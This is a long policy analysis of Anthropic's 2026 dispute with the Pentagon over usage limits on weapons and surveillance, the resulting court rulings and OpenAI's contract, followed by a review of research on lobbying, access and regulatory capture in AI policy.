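Hegseth's case rests on democratic control. Voters elect a president, who commands the military under laws that Congress writes, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over legal uses.

The Pentagon's supporters also make a practical argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the Pentagon in court and warned in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) of "operational uncertainty" when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a commander wants Claude to help direct a defense against drones, and nobody is sure whether that counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said that Anthropic's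 leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a general could reasonably hear it as a requirement to ask a company's permission during a battle.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to run them without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law is out of date because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

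Amodei's argument about weapons is easier for the Pentagon to accept than his argument about surveillance. Manufacturers often warn customers about what a product cannot safely do, and the Pentagon can test whether the warning is right. The argument would also stop applying as models improved. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to help make the technology more reliable. The argument about surveillance conflicts more directly with democratic control, because Amodei wanted the Pentagon to give up something Congress had left legal.

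A company can decline to sell a service for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The two sides could have ended the contract at that point without settling who was right.

Instead, on the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

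### OpenAI's deal

The same day, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI to use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract and lists three "red lines," two of which match Anthropic's. The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract, as OpenAI describes it |
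|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military and intelligence uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added March 2) |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only use and cleared OpenAI staff |

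As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker because it depends on policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim. In the text OpenAI published, the sentence about testing weapons systems cites a Pentagon directive by its date. But the sentence about human control gives no date, so it could refer to whatever policy is in force at the time.

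In practice, OpenAI may have more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters itself, and that the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation, it should have worried more about OpenAI's arrangement than Anthropic's.

OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. One plausible reason the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms is that OpenAI agreed to the phrase "all lawful purposes" and then described its limits largely as things the law or Pentagon policy already forbade. This meant Hegseth could say that no company had a veto and OpenAI that it had kept its red lines.

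OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told it that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, people removed ChatGPT from their phones at nearly four times the usual rate in the days after the announcement, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the country for a while. OpenAI and the Pentagon added the tighter wording on surveillance on March 2.

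### Amodei's leaked memo

Within hours of Trump's order and the OpenAI announcement, Amodei wrote an angry message to his staff. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had announced "straight up lies." He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and because it favored AI regulation.

The Information published the memo on March 4, at a bad time. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's formal designation letter, dated March 3, also reached Anthropic on March 4.

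The memo can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed. The memo may have helped end the talks, because the emails between Amodei and Michael in the court record stop on March 4. But the arrival of the letter could also explain why they stop.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized the next day for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military moved to other products. But officials had already read what he had privately told his staff about them.

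### Two designations and two courts

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth used two laws to exclude the company, which had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
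| Also at issue | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest status | Still in effect on September 25 | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending on November 20 |

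In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon gave its reasons mainly in a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party," and that the risk had grown as Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

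During the lawsuit, the government conceded the technical part of this argument. It accepted that Anthropic had no back door into a model once the military had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. Lin pointed out that Anthropic could have done that even if it had signed the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal to sign therefore did little to explain the designation, while its public criticism of the Pentagon explained it well.

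Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation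 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free speech claim.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't allow the government to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." For other suppliers, this is her most important disagreement with the majority. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what he is doing, Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. The Pentagon could plan around those limits or, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in May, simply not buy the model (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The majority's view is easier to defend for a system that the military already depends on, since a limit can disrupt an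 operation even if everyone knew about it beforehand.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon said in September that it had already stopped using Anthropic's products.

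### Other agencies wanted Mythos

At first, most of the government followed Trump's order. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the nuclear security agency that had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear questions told the company to stop work. On March 2 Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

On April 17 Bessent and Wiles met Amodei at the White House to discuss Mythos, which Anthropic had announced ten days earlier. Isenstadt and Curi reported that both sides had agreed beforehand to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. One official told them that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Even within the Pentagon, the NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos.

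The government was calling Anthropic a security risk in court while asking for its most dangerous model. Lin cited these contacts in August as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The improved relations therefore helped Anthropic's lawsuit, although the company and the government had tried to keep the two separate.

### Goodwill or usefulness?

Anthropic had made some effort to win goodwill. Amodei had apologized, and the company had briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving it to outsiders and had hired consultants close to Trump. These steps led Isenstadt and Curi to tell readers to "expect a deal." But earlier spending of this kind had not protected the company. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republican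 lobbyists.

Mythos's usefulness explains the timing better. Anthropic had not given way on either of its limits since February, but it now had Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in the banking system. A person close to the talks said it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it, and "a gift to China." Tech Brew's *Washington just can't quit Anthropic* also attributed the change mainly to necessity. The Treasury had no obvious substitute for Mythos. The Pentagon, which had OpenAI, Google and xAI for most of what it had used Claude for, stayed hostile.

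Lin's March 26 order also helped by suspending Trump's ban, which let agencies deal with Anthropic without defying the president. The consultants may have helped arrange the meeting, but their task would have been much harder without the model and the court order.

Access gained this way doesn't bring trust. One official complained to Isenstadt and Curi that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." Two months later, the Commerce Department forced Mythos offline.

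### Making policy through contracts

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said the dispute reflects a wider problem with "regulating by contract." She said it gives great power to the agency that negotiates, because its terms become "effectively the de facto policy of the administration." Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want the Pentagon's failed negotiation to bind them.

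One example is whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased data about millions of Americans. If Congress decided this, there would be hearings, a public vote and a rule for every supplier. If an agency issued a regulation, it would normally have to publish a draft and answer comments. Instead, in early 2026 Michael and Amodei argued about it in private emails, and OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on their own terms over a weekend. Another administration could negotiate different terms without announcing them.

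Companies also gain power when they set limits on how the government uses their products. If the Pentagon had badly needed Claude and accepted Anthropic's limits, a private company would have decided part of the country's surveillance policy. People who like those limits might dislike the next supplier's. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI is an argument for changing the law, and a contract clause is at best a temporary substitute.

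### Did refusing make Anthropic more credible?

A refusal is stronger evidence of a company's beliefs when it is expensive. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement of the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 worried business customers contacted it. But by April its annual revenue rate had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Tech Brew. Amodei could not have known in February that the company would do so well, though a skeptic could cite those sales to support Michael's earlier accusation that Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations.

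The refusal clearly helped Anthropic with the public for a time, though app downloads are a weak sign of trust. Its support in court is more impressive. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, Thayer's, for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI policy, also signed a brief for Anthropic. But many of these supporters were defending limits on government power and may not have shared Anthropic's views on weapons or surveillance.

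The judges disagreed about what the refusal showed. Lin relied on Anthropic's conduct throughout the dispute. The limits had been in place for two years, and the company had sent respectful emails and offered to help the military switch to another provider, all of which made it hard to portray Anthropic as a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit's majority saw the same limits as a reason to doubt that the military could rely on Claude.

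There is much less evidence about legislators. Anthropic's lobbyists took the dispute to Congress, but it is unclear whether the refusal won any votes. Any credit it earned there did not prevent distrust of the company over its draft safety bill in October.

The damage within the administration is easier to see, but it varied by official. Within two months, Wiles and Bessent were willing to work with Anthropic. Hegseth was still celebrating in September, when he posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

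Other suppliers now have to consider that ruling before they refuse the government. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what they can safely do. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and had a model that the Treasury wanted. A small software company that sells mainly to the military has neither advantage and would probably accept the government's terms.

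## What research shows about access and influence

Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to Congress and the White House, but it is unclear whether this won any votes. Political scientists also have trouble measuring the influence of older industries. Companies tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them and would probably meet them anyway, so a link between donations and meetings does little to show that money buys access. If a company gives mainly to its opponents instead, its donations can seem to have no effect even when they win some of those opponents over. The best studies avoid both problems by comparing officials or lobbyists who differ in only one respect.

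### Do donors get better meetings?

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend. The group sent every office the same email, except that it described these people as "local campaign donors" to a random third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, report whom each office sent to the meeting.

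| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other local staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and the difference could easily be due to chance, but they met senior people more often. Eight of the 64 "donor" offices sent the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence about representatives alone is weaker because it comes from only eight meetings.

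The experiment measured access but provided almost no evidence about influence. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, which is too few to show whether the better meetings had an effect.

The emails didn't say that anyone had given to that particular representative, so the word "donor" was enough. Anthropic plans to have one person run both its briefings for presidential candidates and its political funding, so a candidate's staff may also treat the briefing differently, even if nobody mentions money.

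The result is harder to apply to someone like OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that if ordinary donors get extra access this easily, big donors must get far more. But Brockman would get most meetings without giving anything, because of his position, so his donation may add little. The experiment also tested only House offices. Commerce secretaries have no campaigns to fund, but the president can fire them and may care who funded his own campaign.

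### What lobbyists sell

A Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist knows how the Senate works and has a relationship with one senator. When that senator retires, the knowledge is as useful as before, but the relationship loses most of its value. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used this difference to separate the value of relationships from the value of knowledge. It followed former congressional aides at lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008 and compared those whose old boss left Congress with those whose old boss stayed.

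Clients who hired former congressional aides as lobbyists were apparently paying for a connection to someone powerful. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. The drop came within six months, and three years later revenue was still about 20 percent lower. Revenue fell by 36 percent if the senator had been on the Finance Committee and by 31 percent if the senator had been on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senator sat on neither committee had no measurable loss, and former House aides lost revenue only if their old boss had been on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee.

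These figures count the full value of every contract a lobbyist worked on, so they aren't salaries. The senators' departures affected only 88 lobbyists. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also left out lobbyists who work directly for a company, because nobody reports how much revenue each one brings in. The results therefore apply more directly to Ballard Partners, the Trump-linked firm that Anthropic hired, than to Anthropic's own seven lobbyists. The study provides no evidence on whether clients benefited from the lobbying they paid for.

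The research suggests that an AI company's hire from government can lose value quickly. Senators serve six-year terms, but most of the White House officials who handled AI at the start of 2026 had left by December. A company that hired someone for a friendship with one of the officials who left has already lost much of what it paid for.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they are connected to when those politicians change committees. For example, if a senator moves from the health committee to the armed services committee, a health care lobbyist who sells a connection to that senator should start working on defense, while one who mainly sells expertise should keep working on health care. The paper also found a group of experts to whom even politicians of the other party listen, so expertise has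 some value, but clients pay extra more consistently for connections.

In a 2011 version of the paper, the three economists used campaign donations to identify which politicians lobbyists were connected to. This is a rough measure, because people can donate to politicians they hardly know, and some close relationships involve no donations.

Expertise may matter more in AI than in most industries, because few officials can check a claim about a new model themselves. In June 2026 the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models only after the company's engineers had changed the safeguards. But Anthropic also had calls with Lutnick that month, and nobody can know whether the government would have lifted the controls without them.

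Both studies rely on what clients pay, and clients can be wrong about what works. A company may also pay a famous former aide mostly to reassure its board. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists the effect of lobbying on which policies governments choose among the main unsolved problems.

### Helping allies

Lobbying can have an effect without changing anyone's mind. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. They called this help a "legislative subsidy," because it gives a busy office free labor and information.

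A senator might want tighter controls on AI chips but have two aides covering technology and dozens of other issues to deal with. Anthropic could explain which chips matter, draft an amendment and find out which colleagues might support it. The company would then have had influence without changing the senator's opinion, because the office would not have had time to write the amendment itself. An observer who looked only for changed votes would miss this influence.

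The theory explains why companies spend so much time with their allies, which would be wasteful if lobbying were only about persuasion. It explains less well why a lobbyist's income falls when a senator they used to work for retires. If clients were buying only research and drafting, that connection should hardly matter, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that connections deserve more weight in the explanation. Connections can also make the drafting more useful, since a senator's office may be more willing to use a draft from someone it knows.

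### Capture through dependence

The theory of regulatory capture is more pessimistic. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, for example by getting the government to require licenses that keep out new competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI, arguing that agencies that lack the expertise to regulate a new technology turn to the industry's experts, who help write the rules meant to constrain the industry.

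A company can influence an official's decision without anyone being corrupt. If an official has to decide whether a model is safe to release and only the developer has tested it, the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to emphasize. Every number it provides may be true, and the official may believe the decision was independent.

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly, to include rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep out competitors. But their definition also requires that the policy harm the public interest and that industry influence produced it. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if it merely benefits from a bad rule they would have written anyway.

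### Interviews with policy experts

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, where companies decide which problems and solutions officials discuss. Advocacy such as private meetings and dinners came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine.

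A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else in the room. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The staffer also recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had gone to work for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful advice about cybercrime with points that suited their employer, and Congress could hardly have gotten the advice without also hearing those points.

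Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. This suggests that Sacks's charge against Anthropic described the less common worry, though it doesn't show that the charge was false.

The study is a useful early account of how companies try to influence policy, but it can't show how often they succeed. The interviewers gave the experts a list of possible methods, which may have prompted them to mention some they would otherwise have left out. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before any American official had forced a frontier model offline and before the companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into election campaigns.

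*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 27 patterns of similar behavior in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence of what companies say in public but poor evidence of private conversations, which Wei's interviewees considered very important.

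### What companies write to regulators

When a federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to ask for public comments and consider them. A company could use these comments to overwhelm the agency with technical material that only the company understands. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies were doing this. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenters.

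Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't gain an advantage from information through comments alone. They also point out that businesses' citation habits conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy.

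Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses may leave the formal argument to their associations. Anthropic's advertisement for a campaign manager describes a similar arrangement, in which the manager helps shape the associations' letters.

A count of citations doesn't show whether a source is good or whether an official read it. "Businesses" here means every company that commented, not only frontier developers. A company that can send its engineers to brief an agency has less reason to put its best evidence in a public letter.

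Public comments also played little part in the most important decisions of 2026, including the private letter that took Anthropic's models offline and the accord that six companies signed at a White House lunch. Even when agencies ask for comments before deciding, the comments often change little. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

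### Safety arguments against regulation

Companies can also use safety research to argue against binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how they do this with evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. A company promises to add safeguards once its evaluations show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which assumes that the evaluations are reliable. When a legislature proposes to make such promises binding, the company replies that the science of evaluation is too young, so the government should fund more research. That research also makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous.

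In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, Amodei called the immaturity of the science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar argument to the federal government in 2023. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

The two claims are compatible. A test can be good enough to justify a company delaying its own release, a decision it can reverse the next day, and still be too crude to write into a law that may last 20 years. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect people and also help a company avoid regulation, and that officials tend to notice only the protection. They don't say that these techniques fail or that companies promote them in bad faith.

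A fair test of the argument is whether a company later accepts binding rules. Anthropic supported California's next attempt, SB 53, which became law in 2025 and mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would make outside evaluations compulsory but set a very high bar for blocking a model. The record so far suggests that Anthropic is more willing to accept outside scrutiny than government power to block its models.

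### What companies asked for and what they got

Comparing what companies asked for with what the government decided is a rough way to look for influence, but it includes the requests that failed. Preemption and chip exports are good subjects for this comparison because the companies disagreed publicly about both.

| Request | Who wanted it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Much of the industry; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 |
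| A federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI and Google, among others; Anthropic only with rigorous federal rules | Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court |
| Keeping and tightening President Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports | Anthropic; Nvidia wanted them gone | Commerce dropped them in May 2025 |
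| Permission to sell advanced chips to China | Nvidia; Anthropic opposed it | The government blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself that summer and allowed the stronger H200 in December |
| Stricter chip controls in general | Anthropic | Commerce restricted sales to some foreign data centers in November 2026 |

The companies had nearly everything that is supposed to produce influence when they sought federal preemption of state AI laws. The president, Sacks and other White House officials supported it, and Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million to support friendly candidates. After two years, the companies had an executive order, which can't repeal a state law, and California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI. From January, the companies will need Democratic votes to get preemption through Congress.

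Anthropic was on the winning side of the 99–1 vote, but the moratorium would almost certainly have failed even if Amodei had said nothing. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children's safety online and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations.

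Trump's executive order matched what OpenAI and Google wanted, but he may not have needed their encouragement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, which has spread among policymakers since 2022, that removing safety rules makes a country more secure by helping it win the AI race. An official who believes this will want to remove state laws even without lobbying. But companies have encouraged the belief and, over several years, may have helped create it. Wei's interviewees said that warnings about an AI race with China were a common argument against regulation.

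Nvidia did best on chip policy, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw Trump days before the H200 decision. His access is a plausible explanation. But Trump also announced that the government would take 25 percent of the H200 revenue, which may have been enough to persuade a president who likes deals. The H20 had been banned and then allowed again within a few months, which doesn't suggest that Nvidia controlled the policy.

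Anthropic lost most of the chip decisions in 2025. In November 2026 it got something closer to what it wanted, after a year in which Commerce had treated it as a problem. Officials may have accepted Anthropic's argument without trusting the company, or reached the same conclusion for their own reasons. Anthropic had also campaigned for export controls for a long time, and Commerce used them against Anthropic's own models.

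### Why a match does not prove influence

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can suit an industry without the industry having captured the regulator. The official may have already agreed with the industry, or another group may have persuaded them. A company may also ask only for what it expects to get, so it can have a high success rate without having any influence.

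Comparing requests with results can also make a success look like a failure. Some industry officials wanted the June executive order to set a 14-day testing window, and it set 30 days instead. That looks more like a victory than a defeat, given that the May draft had a compulsory 60-day evaluation.

The order of events inside the government would provide stronger evidence. If officials had a settled draft, took a call from a chief executive the next day and deleted one paragraph the day after that for the reason he gave, influence would be a very good explanation. Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked for this kind of record in October 2026. Without it, outsiders can usually show that a company had access and liked the result, but not that the access led to the result.

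### Should officials keep their distance?

Officials can't learn much about an unreleased model except from the company that built it. In 2026 developers told the NSA about weaknesses in encryption before the public knew, which gave the government time to prepare. Services Australia had no such relationship with OpenAI, and news of the Medicare breach went to an inbox for tips from the public. An official who avoided AI companies to stay independent would be slower to hear of dangers and no better at judging them. Wei and colleagues also stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

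The problem is that officials usually hear only from the companies. In 2023, 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered were with industry. A small developer, or a patients' group worried about medical records, can be right about a rule but have no chance to say so while officials are deciding what it should cover. One of Wei's interviewees thought this early stage might be the most important.

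Close contact also makes officials dependent on companies. The testing center CAISI, for example, relies on developers to lend it models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the 2024 testing agreements as a sign that the government was letting industry expertise lead regulation. It counts against that view that the testers rejected Anthropic's first repairs in June 2026. That month also showed the danger of favoritism, because officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model but gave Anthropic an order. There may have been good technical reasons for the difference, but no published rule explains it.

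Dickinson goes further, arguing that if industries shape the rules written for them, legislatures should write fewer special rules for new technologies and leave more to general law, such as liability for harm. This would give companies fewer AI rules to influence. But the United States had very little federal AI law in 2026, and officials still made major decisions about AI companies by letter, contract and telephone. Those decisions were harder for outsiders to see or challenge than a statute would have been.

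It is therefore better to keep the contact and make officials less dependent on it. There is still time to do this. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists AI companies' influence among what could stop governments from restraining AI, but classifies that influence as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Published meeting logs

Every senior official who deals with AI could publish a list of meetings and calls with companies, including those with chief executives. The European figure of 77 percent exists only because commissioners register their meetings. American lobbying reports don't name the officials or give the dates of the meetings and calls.

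Meeting logs would do little to restrain companies directly. One of Wei's interviewees expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help slightly, and most doubted that transparency would be enough. A log can show that Huang met Trump on a Wednesday, but not what he said, and anyone who wants to avoid the log can call an official's personal phone.

Public meeting logs would mainly help researchers and congressional committees, who could match the dates of meetings to successive drafts. Each entry should give the meeting's subject and list any documents the company left behind. Reports of security flaws should be left out or published a few months later, because a public entry such as "call about bank payment systems" could alert criminals and make companies less willing to call.

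### Longer cooling-off periods

Most senior officials cannot lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest that such bans could make lobbying much less attractive to former officials, because their connections are worth little once the people they know have left. A longer ban would cover more of the time when those connections are still useful.

A two-year ban on contacting former colleagues would work better in some parts of government than others. Two years after leaving the White House, a former aide might find hardly any old colleagues there, but a former Senate aide might find the same senator chairing the same committee, so the ban would only postpone the benefit. Longer bans on contact would also not stop former aides from giving advice behind the scenes.

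Restricting what testers can do after they leave government may make fewer people want to work there. An engineer who expects to return to industry might accept a rule against lobbying old colleagues but not a ban on working for any AI company. The restriction should therefore cover contact with officials, and perhaps helping others prepare for it, but let former testers do technical work.

### More technical staff in government

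This remedy deals with dependence more directly than the other two. In June 2026, an official with a few good engineers could have checked in an afternoon whether older models could also do what Amazon had made Fable do, and Anthropic's reputation, its donations and its chief executive's manner would have mattered less.

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for fewer than 40 lobbyists at the top of OpenAI's advertised salary range, with nothing left for computers. More money would help only if the center could keep its staff and publish unwelcome results. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, the center's parent institute, and the studies they draw on suggest better pay and working conditions for regulators.

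Who pays for technical staff in Congress also matters. Companies have funded some of these positions, and a former congressional staffer told Wei that extra expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That could be because the experts recognize bad ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions. Public funding would remove one reason to suspect industry influence, but government engineers would still have friends at the companies and might hope to work there.

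The government could also get expertise by letting private bodies check AI developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written before he joined OpenAI, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize several competing organizations to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

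Private certifiers could probably hire engineers more easily than a government agency can. But if developers choose and pay their certifier, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluation with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had an incentive to give good ratings because the banks whose bonds they rated paid them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. To enforce them, the government would need its own engineers who can tell when a certifier has been too lenient.
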